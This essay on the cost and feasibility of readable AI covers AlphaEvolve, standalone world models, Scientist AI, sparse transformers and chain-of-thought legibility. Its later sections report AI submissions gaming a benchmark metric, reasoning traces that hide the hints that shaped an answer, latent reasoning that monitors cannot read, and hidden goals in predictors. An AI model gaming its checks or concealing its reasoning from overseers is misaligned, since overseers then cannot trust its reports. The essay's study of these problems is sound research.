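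AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, can rewrite whole files with hundreds of lines of code. It uses more capable language models than FunSearch did and needs thousands of proposals instead of millions. Its developers used it to improve the rule that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine wastes capacity if it runs out of memory while its processors are still partly free, or the other way round. AlphaEvolve tested candidate rules in a simulator based on past workloads and found one that is short enough to write here. If a job would use a share $a$ of a machine's free processor capacity and a share $b$ of its free memory, the machine's score is

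$$-\left(a + b + \frac{a}{b} + \frac{b}{a}\right)$$

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score. The two fractions add up to at least 2, and they equal 2 only when $a = b$. The rule therefore prefers machines where the job uses both resources evenly. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 free cores and 16 free gigabytes scores −3. One with 4 free cores and 64 free gigabytes scores −4.9, because the job would leave it with plenty of memory and few cores to go with it. The terms $a$ and $b$ on their own favour emptier machines.

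Google reported that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide, and that it had been in use for over a year when AlphaEvolve was announced. The developers said they preferred the rule to a policy from deep reinforcement learning because it performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. They did not have to give up performance for legibility here, but the task turned out to have a very short solution.

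### The cost of searching and the cost of using the result

The search that produced the scheduling rule used large neural networks, and many of their proposals were useless. Using the rule takes only a few divisions and additions per machine. For a company with a million machines, saving 0.7% of capacity would free the equivalent of 7,000 machines. Even if the search had occupied 1,000 machines for a month, the company would recover that computation in less than five days.

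Searching for a scientific law can also be cheap. Zheng and colleagues spent about $10,000 on roughly 28,500 attempts at NewtonBench tasks, or about 35 cents each, not counting the cost of training the language models. Once a correct law is found, anyone can use it for almost nothing. If people instead asked the language model for every prediction, they would pay each time and have to trust each answer separately.

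PySR starts its search from scratch for every new dataset, but training can replace part of that search. Otte, Franke and Hutter (2026), in *Improving Neural Symbolic Regression with a Diverse Prior and Post-Training Alignment*, trained a 94-million-parameter transformer once, on about 62 million synthetic datasets, to output formulas directly. The model had the best average rank for accuracy on the real-world part of a standard benchmark. The training is worthwhile only if there are many datasets to fit, but the result for each one is still a readable formula.

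An opaque search that uses a lot of compute can therefore produce a readable program that takes little compute to run. People can check the scheduling rule without understanding how the language model came up with it. This works only if a short program can do the job well. If the best solution needs millions of learned numbers, a better search will not make it readable.

### The need for a reliable test

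FunSearch and AlphaEvolve can only improve what their tests measure. A data-centre simulator can score thousands of rules, but many scientific ideas take months of laboratory work to test, and no program can yet score how illuminating a theory is. FunSearch also works best when the score reflects small improvements, because a pass-or-fail test doesn't show which failed attempts are closer to a solution.

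Flawed tests can reward bad answers. NewtonBench's measure of numerical error skips inputs where a formula gives no valid prediction. Mandve and Fernando found 14 submissions that received an ordinary score this way, including one that gave predictions for only 770 of 4,259 inputs. The measure also ignores the sign of a prediction. Huang and colleagues added a check for formulas that hid lookup tables or too many fitted constants, and 9.3% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's entries failed it, compared with 0.8% of GPT-6's. If the code is legible, a person reading it can spot a lookup table that a numerical score would not reveal.

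Good test results also do not explain why a program works. Engineers can see that the scheduling rule balances processors and memory, but they cannot tell from the formula why its four terms should have equal weight, or whether the rule would still work well if Google's workloads changed. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Strassen's algorithm twice. Anyone can check the method with algebra, but the steps do not show why 48 multiplications are enough.

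People can sometimes work out the explanation afterwards. When FunSearch's developers read one of its programs for a problem related to the point sets, they noticed that it relied on symmetries they had not built in. They restricted the search to solutions with those symmetries and found better ones.

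## The argument for AI built on a readable world model

Google's readable scheduling rule does one narrow job. Some AI safety researchers hope for a readable world model that covers far more, such as human biology or most of what science studies. A world model is the part of an AI system that predicts how its environment behaves. If people could read it, they could check what the system expects to happen before acting on its advice.

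The argument that this could work has four premises:

1. People can understand the world in layers, each of which is simple to someone who knows the layers before it.
2. The most compact description of the world follows these layers.
3. Researchers can find that description at a reasonable cost.
4. It would be useful enough to compete with opaque AI.

### A world model without an agent

Thane Ruthenis makes the fullest version of the argument in *Research Agenda: Synthesizing Standalone World-Models* (2025). Ruthenis doubts that researchers will learn to align AI agents in time, and proposes building a world model with no agent attached. People would search it for knowledge such as how to enhance adult intelligence, upload a human mind or fully interpret a neural network. Ruthenis compares reading the model to a mixture of understanding a huge codebase and learning new physics from a textbook.

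The proposed method is compression. A program searches for the shortest description of a large and varied dataset, and researchers measure each description's length in a language people already read, such as Python.

Symbolic AI has a poor record, and Ruthenis accepts that symbolic methods are a bad way to learn, because there is often no easy path from one set of rules to a better one. But the agenda requires only a process that outputs a symbolic model. That process may use neural networks or any other method, much as AlphaEvolve used language models to find a one-line rule.

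### Layers in a gas and in a molecule

The clearest example of a higher layer is a gas in a box. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (John Wentworth, 2025) uses it to explain natural abstraction, the idea that some summaries of a physical system are useful to any mind that has to predict it. Each collision between molecules multiplies an observer's uncertainty about their velocities. If it multiplied the uncertainty by ten, someone who knew the velocities to twenty decimal places would know nothing useful about them after each molecule had collided twenty times, which takes a few billionths of a second in ordinary air. After that, only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume still help with prediction, because they do not change, so even a superintelligence would have to use them.

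Wentworth's mathematical version of such a summary is a natural latent. Let $X_1, \dots, X_n$ be separate parts of a system and $\Lambda$ a summary of it. Once an observer knows $\Lambda$, the parts should reveal nothing more about each other:

$$P(X_1, \dots, X_n \mid \Lambda) = \prod_i P(X_i \mid \Lambda)$$

The observer should also be able to work out $\Lambda$ with any one part missing. Temperature roughly meets both conditions. Distant regions of the gas are related only through such shared quantities, and thermometers in different regions give about the same reading.

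Natural latents help to identify which variables belong in a higher layer of a readable world model. They help much less with finding the laws that relate those variables. Wentworth lists two other gaps: how best to write the variables down, and how to get from a summary back to a plausible arrangement of the molecules.

Some facts may have no simple explanation at any layer. A commenter on Wentworth's post points out that nobody can explain intuitively why methanol freezes at −98°C rather than −96°C, because the answer depends on a vast number of interactions between molecules. Another commenter thought it might be possible to explain intuitively why it doesn't freeze at −108°C. A chemist can still read the code of a simulation that produces the right number, so a model can have readable rules even if some of its predictions can't be explained intuitively.

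Ruthenis's main evidence for layers is human knowledge. With a very small working memory, people can understand a body through its organs and cells, and an economy through its firms and governments. Science extends this approach to subjects nobody could grasp in one step.

But science may look more legible than it is. In an online discussion of the agenda, one critic pointed out that science is a collective effort, so it can accumulate only the steps that people can explain to each other. Textbooks would look much as they do now even if half of all useful insights were impossible to put into words. An individual scientist's progress often depends on things like research taste (a sense of which problems and ideas are promising), which scientists find hard to explain even to themselves.

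Ruthenis replied that every ordinary concept, such as "cat" or "tree", is a variable that people can retrieve and reason with, and that a superhuman model they understood equally well would contain much new knowledge. That seems right, but this kind of understanding is weaker than the agenda's comparison with code suggests. Most people can use the concept of a cat but can't write down how they recognise one. Ruthenis expects the finished model to be understandable at every level, but would settle for one that is as clear to people as their own concepts.

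### From compact to readable

Layers can shorten a description by storing shared information only once. If a tissue has 1,000 cells, and each cell's state depends on 100 bits common to all of them plus 10 bits specific to that cell, then describing every cell separately takes 110,000 bits. Describing the tissue first, and then how each cell differs, reduces the total to 10,100 bits.

A reader of the agenda objected that if the lowest-level laws are short and deterministic, those laws and a starting state already generate everything that happens later, so the shortest description needs no higher layers such as cells or tissues. Ruthenis answered that predicting a chaotic system further ahead requires more decimal places of the starting state, and that facts about higher layers may be a more compact way to supply those digits. Ruthenis described this reasoning as "pretty raw".

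Limited computing power is a better reason to expect layers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. It would give each theory a probability based on how short the theory is and how well it predicts the data. But the system can only estimate how well a theory predicts, and when the calculations require too much computing power, its rough approximations will make a good theory look bad.

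The table shows how this could happen, with made-up numbers. Each total is a description length, which covers both the theory and the data.

| Theory of a large molecule | Bits to state the theory | Total with unlimited computing | Total with affordable computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum physics | 1,000 | 11,000 | 51,000 |
| Chemistry | 5,000 | 17,000 | 17,000 |

Quantum physics is shorter and more accurate than chemistry, but using it properly takes more computation than the system has, so the system uses chemistry. For the same reason, it would use biology rather than chemistry to study an organism. The second premise therefore seems more plausible if "compact" also covers the computation needed to use the description.

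Bengio and colleagues then argue that theories chosen because they are compact and need little computation will tend to be interpretable, because human scientists prefer the same qualities. They expect sparse causal models, in which each mechanism involves only a few variables. The step from compactness to interpretability is the weakest part of the argument. A compact formula can be meaningless, like the one with nested cosines, and the shortest version of a program has one-letter variable names and no comments. Ruthenis also expects some of this "code-golfing", but thinks practical adjustments could reduce it. Scientist AI has an advantage because its variables are statements in ordinary language.

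A compact description could contain an opaque network. Ruthenis expects the length penalty to rule this out, because a program would have to list every weight. However, a program can include a short training procedure instead. The procedure predicts the next piece of data, reads a correction, updates the network's weights and repeats, so it rebuilds the network as it unpacks the data. Some of the best text compressors work this way. Ruthenis's argument therefore holds only if a layered description is shorter than a training script plus its corrections, and nobody has shown this for a large body of real data.

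### The search for the description

Ruthenis divides the search into three problems. The first is to find the higher-level thing behind many low-level variables, such as the cell behind its molecules. The second, which Ruthenis calls "truesight", is to recognise a known thing when it appears in different data. A news site's front page, for instance, describes different parts of the world every day. The third is to cut raw data into samples that share one structure.

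These problems are circular. A learner needs many samples of cells to learn what a cell is, but can't pick out those samples without some idea of what a cell is. In September 2025, Ruthenis considered the theory for finding higher-level variables well developed, but had not yet put truesight into mathematical form and had only preliminary ideas about assembling the samples. Ruthenis gave more detail in four follow-up posts that month.

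A commenter on Wentworth's post explains why the route to a solution matters as much as the solution. Suppose a model has twelve parts with ten options each. If the predictions don't improve until all twelve parts are right, a search may have to try $10^{12}$ combinations. If each group of three parts improves the predictions separately, the search needs to try at most $4 \times 10^3$. Learning methods like gradient descent depend on such intermediate improvements. This supports Ruthenis's distinction, because a network may offer more useful half-finished versions of a model than Python does. But the process must eventually turn what the network has learned into symbols.

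Ruthenis argues that this translation adds only a fixed cost. Any general-purpose programming language can run programs written in another by means of an interpreter, so for data $x$ and any language $L$, the shortest descriptions satisfy

$$K_{\text{Python}}(x) \le K_L(x) + c_L$$

where $c_L$ is the length of the interpreter and does not depend on $x$. The inequality limits length only. It says nothing about how long a computer would need to find the Python program, and the result could be an interpreter followed by a long program in a language nobody knows. Ruthenis's answer is that the shortest way to define an unfamiliar language would be a chain of simple definitions that people could follow one at a time.

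*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, an earlier essay, is more optimistic about the networks themselves. It predicts that an AI's world model will become a separate module whose many parts share a consistent format and match concepts people recognise. If so, researchers who worked out the format could interpret the whole model at once.

A researcher in program induction, the field that infers programs from data, told Ruthenis that the agenda seems to need a revolution in that field or even a complete solution to its central problem. Ruthenis replied that a hard problem in one field can be easy with another field's tools, as cars made it possible to travel at 120 kilometres per hour without breeding faster horses. The researcher was not persuaded, saying that people in program induction have long used neural networks and hierarchical representations and that it was unclear what natural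 abstraction would add in practice. Ruthenis continued the discussion in private, so outsiders cannot judge the answer. The objection is fair, because although programs have modelled some games very well, people or software supplied clean objects in those cases.

Learned world models for robots and cars are also still far from readable. In *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025) reviewed existing designs and found none fully interpretable in physical terms. Some have nearly readable rules of motion but describe the scene poorly. Others keep a clear three-dimensional map but predict its future with a black box. Peper and colleagues propose separate parts for the vehicle's own motion, its interactions with others and everything else that matters. The last part would stay opaque. This is a reasonable compromise, but the opaque part could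 end up making most of the prediction, as the hybrid river models showed.

In a later progress report, Ruthenis gave a 50% chance of having the necessary theory within 2027 and an 80% chance by the end of 2028. Ruthenis said the project was most likely to fail unexpectedly at the step of finding an algorithm that runs in a practical amount of time, which might require an insight as large as deep learning. There is no working system to test yet.

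### Symbols without meaning

Even a successful search might produce a model that people can't read. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), Wentworth argued that explicit models look clear largely because people have labelled them. An arrow from "rain" to "wet pavement" is easy to understand. If a program discovered the same relation, it might write that entity 92852384 causes entity 8593483, and readers would have to work out what the numbers refer to.

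In one forum debate, a sceptic thought that five million lines of Python with a million nonsense variable names would be only a little easier to understand than an image classifier with 100 million weights. The other side replied that people can prove things about code and simplify it without changing what it does. For example, a network trained to find the remainder after division may use sums of waves, while Python does it with a single symbol. The sceptic answered that arithmetic is a special case, because the Python version has no unlabelled parts to interpret.

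Both are right about their own examples, and more of the world is like images than like arithmetic. Labels can also be wrong, as with the groundwater store that went unused in the hybrid river models. So besides having labels, a reader has to be able to change a part of the model and correctly predict what will happen.

Another commenter on Ruthenis's post doubted that a model could be both powerful and easy to interpret, and cited a 2006 theorem by Shane Legg. Legg proved that a prediction method a computer can run needs a more complicated program to predict more kinds of patterns, even though Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that no computer can carry out, has a short definition. Ruthenis answered that a complicated model can still be easy to navigate. Wikipedia, for example, is far too complicated to hold in mind, but people can use it by looking up one article at a time.

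The theorem does not rule out a readable world model, but the comparison with Wikipedia slightly overstates how readable such a model would be. Someone checking a prediction may need to consider many parts of the model at once, as with PoE-World's hundreds of small rules.

### Readable theories and opaque answers

The 2025 design for Scientist AI is meant to be useful without every part being readable. Its world model proposes theories and assigns them probabilities, and a neural network called the inference machine uses them to answer questions. Go illustrates why the two differ, since its rules fit on about a page of code but playing it well takes a large network.

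Bengio and colleagues argue that separating the world model from the inference machine would reduce the need for real-world data. A short theory takes relatively few observations to identify. Once the system has good theories, it can use them to generate as many artificial examples as its computing power allows and train the inference machine on those. AlphaGo's successors similarly became superhuman by training on games they played against themselves.

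In Go, however, the programmers supplied the rules. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this approach has generally been less successful when a system has to learn its world model. A network trained on examples from a wrong theory will learn the theory's mistakes, and may exploit them. Bengio and colleagues plan to reduce the effect of such mistakes by keeping many plausible theories and averaging over them. They also argue, but do not show experimentally, that Scientist AI could predict as well as a single large network, or better, while being much more interpretable.

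People could question the system about its theories, but they generally couldn't interpret the inference machine's quick answers. The paper compares this to a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but pours a drink by intuition.

The 2026 version relies even more on a neural network. In Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a network estimates the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true. A second component, the Explainer, can suggest intermediate statements that bear on the answer. Suppose $y$ is a mathematical conjecture, $x$ is what mathematicians already know and $z$ is the statement that a certain proof sketch is sound. Then

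$$Q(y \mid x) = Q(z \mid x)\,Q(y \mid x, z) + Q(\text{not } z \mid x)\,Q(y \mid x, \text{not } z)$$

If the network gives the sketch an 80% chance of being sound, and gives the conjecture a 95% chance of being true if the sketch is sound and a 40% chance if it isn't, then the conjecture's overall probability is $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.84$. A mathematician can examine the sketch, which makes this answer easier to check. But all three input probabilities still come from the network's opaque weights.

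The 2026 safety argument relies mainly on a training process that never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world, and it does not require anyone to read the model. To cause serious harm, the network would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that such networks are rare and that nothing in the training favours them. They also prove that, under their assumptions, the chance of producing one is small. The proof covers only hidden goals, not misuse or ordinary mistakes.

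The approach still lacks an important component, a way to convert raw text into statements that distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true". The system needs this to learn from what people write without adopting their errors and aims. The 2026 paper lists the requirements for this step but gives no algorithm.

LawZero, the non-profit behind the project, has Bengio as its scientific director. Its announcement of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), says that the design involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if that is true of the training objective, it does not mean that Scientist AI would match an ordinary language model that cost the same to train. The announcement also proposes experiments to test the assumptions. On 27 July, LawZero (2026) reported a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA to help train and evaluate the main components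 at scale. That work could show whether the design is competitive.

### Goals, attention and the four-generation guess

A world model has to leave almost everything out, and deciding what to include may require goals. A commenter on Ruthenis's agenda observed that someone who cared enough about wrinkled shirts could learn more about them than anyone has ever known, including whether a sheep's diet affects how its wool creases. Because there are endless topics like this, and even more possible inventions, the commenter concluded that only an agent that wants something can tell which facts are worth finding.

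Ruthenis replied that researchers can focus the model on a subject by choosing its data, for example by using only data about biology. Ruthenis also argued that a model does not need to store every possible invention, just as people do not store the idea of a triangular light bulb until they need it. The model only has to contain the concepts, which a human user can combine to get what they want.

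These replies answer the objection for well-defined subjects, but they leave much of the work to the human user, who must search thousands of concepts for a useful combination. Automating that search would bring back something like an agent. Scientist AI's designers accept this and put any goal-directed steps in separate code that people can inspect. The code uses the predictor to estimate how likely an action is to cause harm, and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

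The critic who said that science accumulates only explainable steps also guessed that making a model readable would sacrifice about four GPT generations of capability. In this estimate, a model at the level of a future GPT-10, if people understood it as well as they understand their own knowledge, would be about as useful as GPT-6. This loss is an alignment tax, the capability that developers give up for a safer design. The critic called the estimate a wild guess with huge uncertainty and gave no calculation. It is also hard to interpret because a GPT generation is not a fixed amount of capability.

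The guess is less informative than the disagreement behind it, which is about how good a readable model has to be. The critic thinks it has to compete with the current way of building AI, and that providing a lot of new knowledge is not enough. Ruthenis wants the model for a few particular problems, so it could be worse than a chatbot at nearly everything else and still be good enough. That standard is much lower, but other developers could still build more capable opaque systems in the meantime.

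Several commenters warned that success could make AI agents more dangerous, because anyone who obtained a much better world model could train an agent to plan with it. Ruthenis agrees and intends to share the most sensitive ideas only with people who understand the risk.

### Proofs about a readable model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a narrower use for the world model. The proposal has three parts: a world model, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm. The AI system that acts in the world can stay opaque, provided the verifier can show that its actions meet the specification according to the world model. The world model could be anything from a black-box simulator to a set of equations that experts have audited, and the guarantee is more convincing when people can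 check more of the model.

Consider a controller that fills a 100-litre water tank. In its world model, water flows in at no more than 2 litres per minute and the valve takes up to 10 minutes to close. If the controller starts closing the valve at 75 litres, a verifier can prove that the level will not pass 95 litres. But if the real inflow is 3 litres per minute, the tank can overflow even though the proof contains no mistake. An engineer reading the model might notice that the 2-litre figure is wrong, but would not know where to look for the same error in a neural network.

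Critics object that the real world is not written in a formal language, so a proof about a model may have little to do with what an AI system does in practice. Engineers can state the important assumptions for a tank or a computer chip in a few lines, but for a system that talks to millions of people, they would need a model of how people react, and they have nothing close to that. The proposal therefore looks most realistic for narrow systems, which don't need a complete world model and so avoid most of the search that Ruthenis's agenda requires.

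### AI labour for writing explicit models

In the discussion of Ruthenis's agenda, one critic drew on the Bitter Lesson to argue that making a model readable would take far too many hours of human work, even if it added little computation. The critic said developers get a better return from scaling up opaque models, because computing power grows exponentially while the number of researchers hardly changes. Ruthenis replied that general-purpose methods would do all the work except the final reading. The critic doubted that this was possible before AI could automate AI research, at which point human researchers would no longer need the agenda.

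Evidence from 2026 has weakened the objection, because the speed at which people can write explicit code and proofs no longer limits how much they can produce. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude, supervised by one engineer, moved Bun, a software project with about 535,000 lines of code, to the programming language Rust in 11 days. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after repairing bugs it had found. Verifying one operating-system kernel, seL4, had once taken 20 person-years.

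But both projects started with an exact standard of success. The old version of Bun determined what the new one should do, and a proof checker accepts or rejects each proof without human judgement. The proofs also cover limited claims, for example that certain single-threaded test programs cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. Someone modelling a cell has no finished version to copy and must use experiments to find out which mechanisms the model is missing.

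Xia's river model, CaRT+, is a closer comparison, because AI coding agents helped build it and it roughly matched an LSTM on gauged rivers. But Xia could test each change against decades of flow records. AI labour can therefore make explicit models much more competitive where there is plenty of data to check them against. It also speeds up research on opaque models, so it does not remove their advantage everywhere.

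Reading code has not become faster in the same way. At 200 lines an hour, a typical pace for careful code review, one person would need about 2,700 hours to read a program the length of Bun, or more than a year of full-time work. Ruthenis expects people to read only the modules they need and to use language models for help. People who use a language model have to trust its explanation of the code unless they can check it. A formal proof makes this possible, because a small, well-tested program checks the proof and people only have to read the statement it proves. To check a model of a cell, they would have to compare its predictions with new experiments, and the laboratory work would take as long as it does now.

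## What readability costs in general-purpose AI

Researchers have built small readable systems and compared their performance with that of opaque ones, though nobody has built a readable model of most of the world. Their comparisons give firmer estimates of the alignment tax than the guess that it amounts to four GPT generations.

### Measuring the cost

Researchers can measure the cost as the score a readable model loses at equal compute, or as the extra compute it needs to match the opaque model's score. A scaling curve converts one into the other. Suppose an opaque language model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, follows

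$$L(C) = 1.7 + 0.3\,C^{-0.15}$$

where $C$ is the training compute as a multiple of some starting budget, and 1.7 is a floor that no model can get below. The numbers are made up, though the exponent is close to published estimates for language models. At the starting budget, the opaque model has a loss of 2.0. If a readable model with the same budget has a loss of 2.3, it is only as good as an opaque model trained with a hundredth of the compute, because $0.3 \times 100^{0.15}$ is about 0.6. A loss that looks 15% worse therefore wastes 99% of the budget.

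Closing the same gap in loss also takes proportionally more compute for better models. On this curve, lowering the loss from 3.1 to 3.0 takes 1.6 times as much compute, while lowering it from 2.1 to 2.0 takes 6.8 times as much. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, complains that interpretability papers often report results on a linear scale, which hides this difference.

### Tables of data

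The best evidence that a model can be readable without losing accuracy comes from tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or blood pressure. Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that simple models of such data often predict about as well as complex ones. In one of her examples, a list of three rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring system that American courts use.

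Additive models are a more flexible readable option. They predict

$$\beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_k(x_k)$$

where each $f_i$ is a learned curve that people can plot. Some versions add terms for pairs of columns. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2025), Kruschel and colleagues compared additive models with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 datasets, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

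Tabular foundation models are harder to match. TabPFN (Hollmann and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) is a transformer trained in advance on millions of synthetic tables. It predicts the missing answers in a new table without further training. On classification datasets with up to 10,000 rows, it performed better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods did after four hours of tuning. Explicit structure should help most on small datasets, but TabPFN already has an inductive bias from the synthetic tables. Most of the methods it beat were also opaque, so this result does not directly measure how much performance is lost by using a readable model. The TabArena benchmark (Erickson and colleagues, 2025) did include a readable additive model, which ranked below well-tuned boosted trees and the leading neural networks.

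Rudin's claim therefore still holds for many individual tables, but people who always use a readable model now lose some accuracy on average. An opaque network can also produce a readable model. For example, GAMformer (2024) is a transformer that takes a table as input and outputs the curves of an additive model. AlphaEvolve's search similarly produced a readable scheduling rule.

Linear models and decision trees do not carry over to text or images. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice et al., 2026) points out that these methods assume their inputs are concepts people understand. A single pixel or one number in a word's internal representation is not such a concept, so a general-purpose model has to learn its concepts before anyone can read how it combines them.

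### Transformers with few connections

Removing most of a network's connections can make those learned concepts easier to find. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with small transformers trained on Python code. They started with a full network. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each neuron was connected to very few others.

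To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, which they call a circuit, that could still do the task with every other neuron frozen at its average activity. They then counted the circuit's connections. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same overall loss.

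The circuit for closing strings has just nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another identifies its type. Later in the network, an attention head finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

Another circuit detects whether a list is nested inside another list. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. The researchers predicted that the model would therefore classify long nested lists as flat, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Using an understanding of the circuit to predict errors on new inputs is better evidence that the circuit is legible than its small size is.

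Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than dense models of comparable ability, for both training and use. On the example curve, this inefficiency would raise the loss from 2.0 to between 2.3 and 2.55.

Sparse networks are inefficient partly because of hardware. Graphics chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the units that do this manage about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip manages about 60 trillion. A network with a thousandth of the weights should need far less arithmetic, but its scattered weights can't use the fast units efficiently. Training also still calculates updates for the missing weights, in case any need to be restored. Better software could reduce the inefficiency, but Gao and colleagues think unstructured sparse networks will probably never approach the efficiency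 of dense ones.

Among sparse models with the same number of nonzero weights, wider networks were both more capable and easier to read. But the researchers could not keep their models interpretable while scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Longer training tended to lower the loss but make the circuits bigger.

Interpreting a model also takes human labour. A researcher needed about a day to explain each of three circuits, which were chosen because they looked simple. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

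### Language models with named concepts

People have to work out what each neuron in a sparse network means. In a concept bottleneck model, developers instead choose named concepts in advance and train the network to score how strongly each one applies to the text. A weighted sum of these scores predicts the next token.

Barbiero and colleagues trained four small language models of this kind, using 623 concepts, and an opaque model of similar size on simple children's stories. Three of the four had a residual, an extra, unnamed channel that carries whatever the concepts miss. The table shows perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better), and how much the predictions changed when the researchers altered a concept.

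| Model | Unnamed channel | Perplexity compared with the opaque model | Effect of altering a concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts only | None | More than 10 times higher | Strongest |
| Unconstrained residual | Can carry anything | Within a small factor | About a third of the strongest |
| Steerling-style | Trained to avoid concept information | Within a small factor | Weakest |
| Isolated residual | Cannot affect how the concept part trains | Lowest of the four | About two-thirds of the strongest |

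According to the paper's abstract, interpretable language models match opaque ones, but "within a small factor" is a weaker result. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a 20% higher perplexity adds 0.18 to the loss. On the example curve, cutting an opaque model's budget to about a 24th of the full amount raises its loss by the same amount.

As in the hybrid river models, much of the accuracy comes from the part that people can't interpret. When the researchers switched off the isolated residual, perplexity rose to about the level of the concepts-only model. But the isolated design preserves some control. Turning on a group of concepts more than doubled the probability of related words, even with the residual active.

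The largest model of this kind, Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, has about 33,000 concepts with human-supervised meanings and another 101,000 learned without supervision. Barbiero and colleagues looked only at the supervised concepts and found that about 500 of them accounted for nearly all of the model's sensitivity to its input. Five hundred concepts are still too many for a person to follow at once. Keeping only the 16 most active made the dependence easy to trace but made the predictions worse.

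The names given to concepts can also be wrong. Developers often use existing AI models to label concepts, so Barbiero and colleagues asked three vision-language models to compare the redness of images. The models' answers differed in most cases, and two models could change their answer when the images swapped places.

### Written reasoning

Written reasoning is the main case in which readable structure made general-purpose AI more capable. Wei and colleagues showed in 2022 that a large language model solves more problems if its prompt contains worked examples with the intermediate steps written out. On grade-school mathematics, this raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM from about 18% to 57%. Each written step gives the network more computation and a place to store intermediate results. Writing out the steps takes more compute per answer, but developers do it because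 it works, and making the steps readable requires nothing extra.

Text can carry much less information than a network's internal state, though. Each GPT-2 token is one of about 50,000 possibilities, so it carries at most 16 bits, while the internal state at each position contains 768 numbers or more. Hao and colleagues (2024) tried to use that capacity in Coconut, a method that feeds the network's final internal state back in as its next input without turning it into a word. They compared it with written reasoning in GPT-2, counting the tokens in the answer as steps.

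| Method | Grade-school mathematics: accuracy, steps | Logic puzzles that need planning: accuracy, steps |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 16.5%, 2.2 | 76.7%, 8.2 |
| Written reasoning | 42.9%, 25.0 | 77.5%, 49.4 |
| Coconut | 34.1%, 8.2 | 97.0%, 14.2 |

Coconut used about a third as many steps in both cases. It was less accurate on the mathematics but much more accurate on the puzzles, perhaps because an internal state can represent several possible routes at once, while a sentence usually follows one. A successor called CODI (Shen and colleagues, 2025) matched written reasoning on the mathematics at GPT-2's size, with about a third of the length. Hidden reasoning has a disadvantage in training because the network has to compute Coconut's hidden steps one after another, whereas it can process written steps in parallel if they are already in the training data.

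At this scale, readable reasoning takes about 3 to 3.5 times as many steps as Coconut and is less accurate on some problems. These disadvantages may be growing as models learn to do more without writing anything down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. It also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

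### Whether the text reflects the computation

Written reasoning makes a model easier to understand only if it shows how the model reached its answer. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's only 39%.

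Barbiero and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 differently, by measuring which small changes to its internal activity would alter its answer and which would alter its written explanation. On a scale from 0, where the explanation covers everything the answer depends on, to 1, where it covers nothing, the scores were consistently above 0.8. They conclude that the explanation and the answer rely on largely separate information. The test is indirect, because they did not edit the reasoning to see whether the answer changed. In Coconut's comparison, GPT-2 solved far fewer mathematics problems without written steps, so such steps can matter a great deal to the answer and still leave out an important influence on it.

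Developers can train models to write answers that are easier to check, but this also has a drawback. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI studied this trade-off in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), using grade-school mathematics. When they trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became harder to follow, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging them. They then trained the model against a smaller one that checked its solutions. In some rounds the larger model had to write correct solutions that would convince the checker, and in others convincing wrong ones, which taught the checker to spot errors.

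People then found the correct solutions easier to check, but the model was less accurate than one trained only for correctness. The paper calls this loss a legibility tax. An easily checked solution still may not describe how the network found it. This hardly matters for mathematics, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model came up with it, but it matters more when people want to know a model's motives.

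### Explaining opaque models after training

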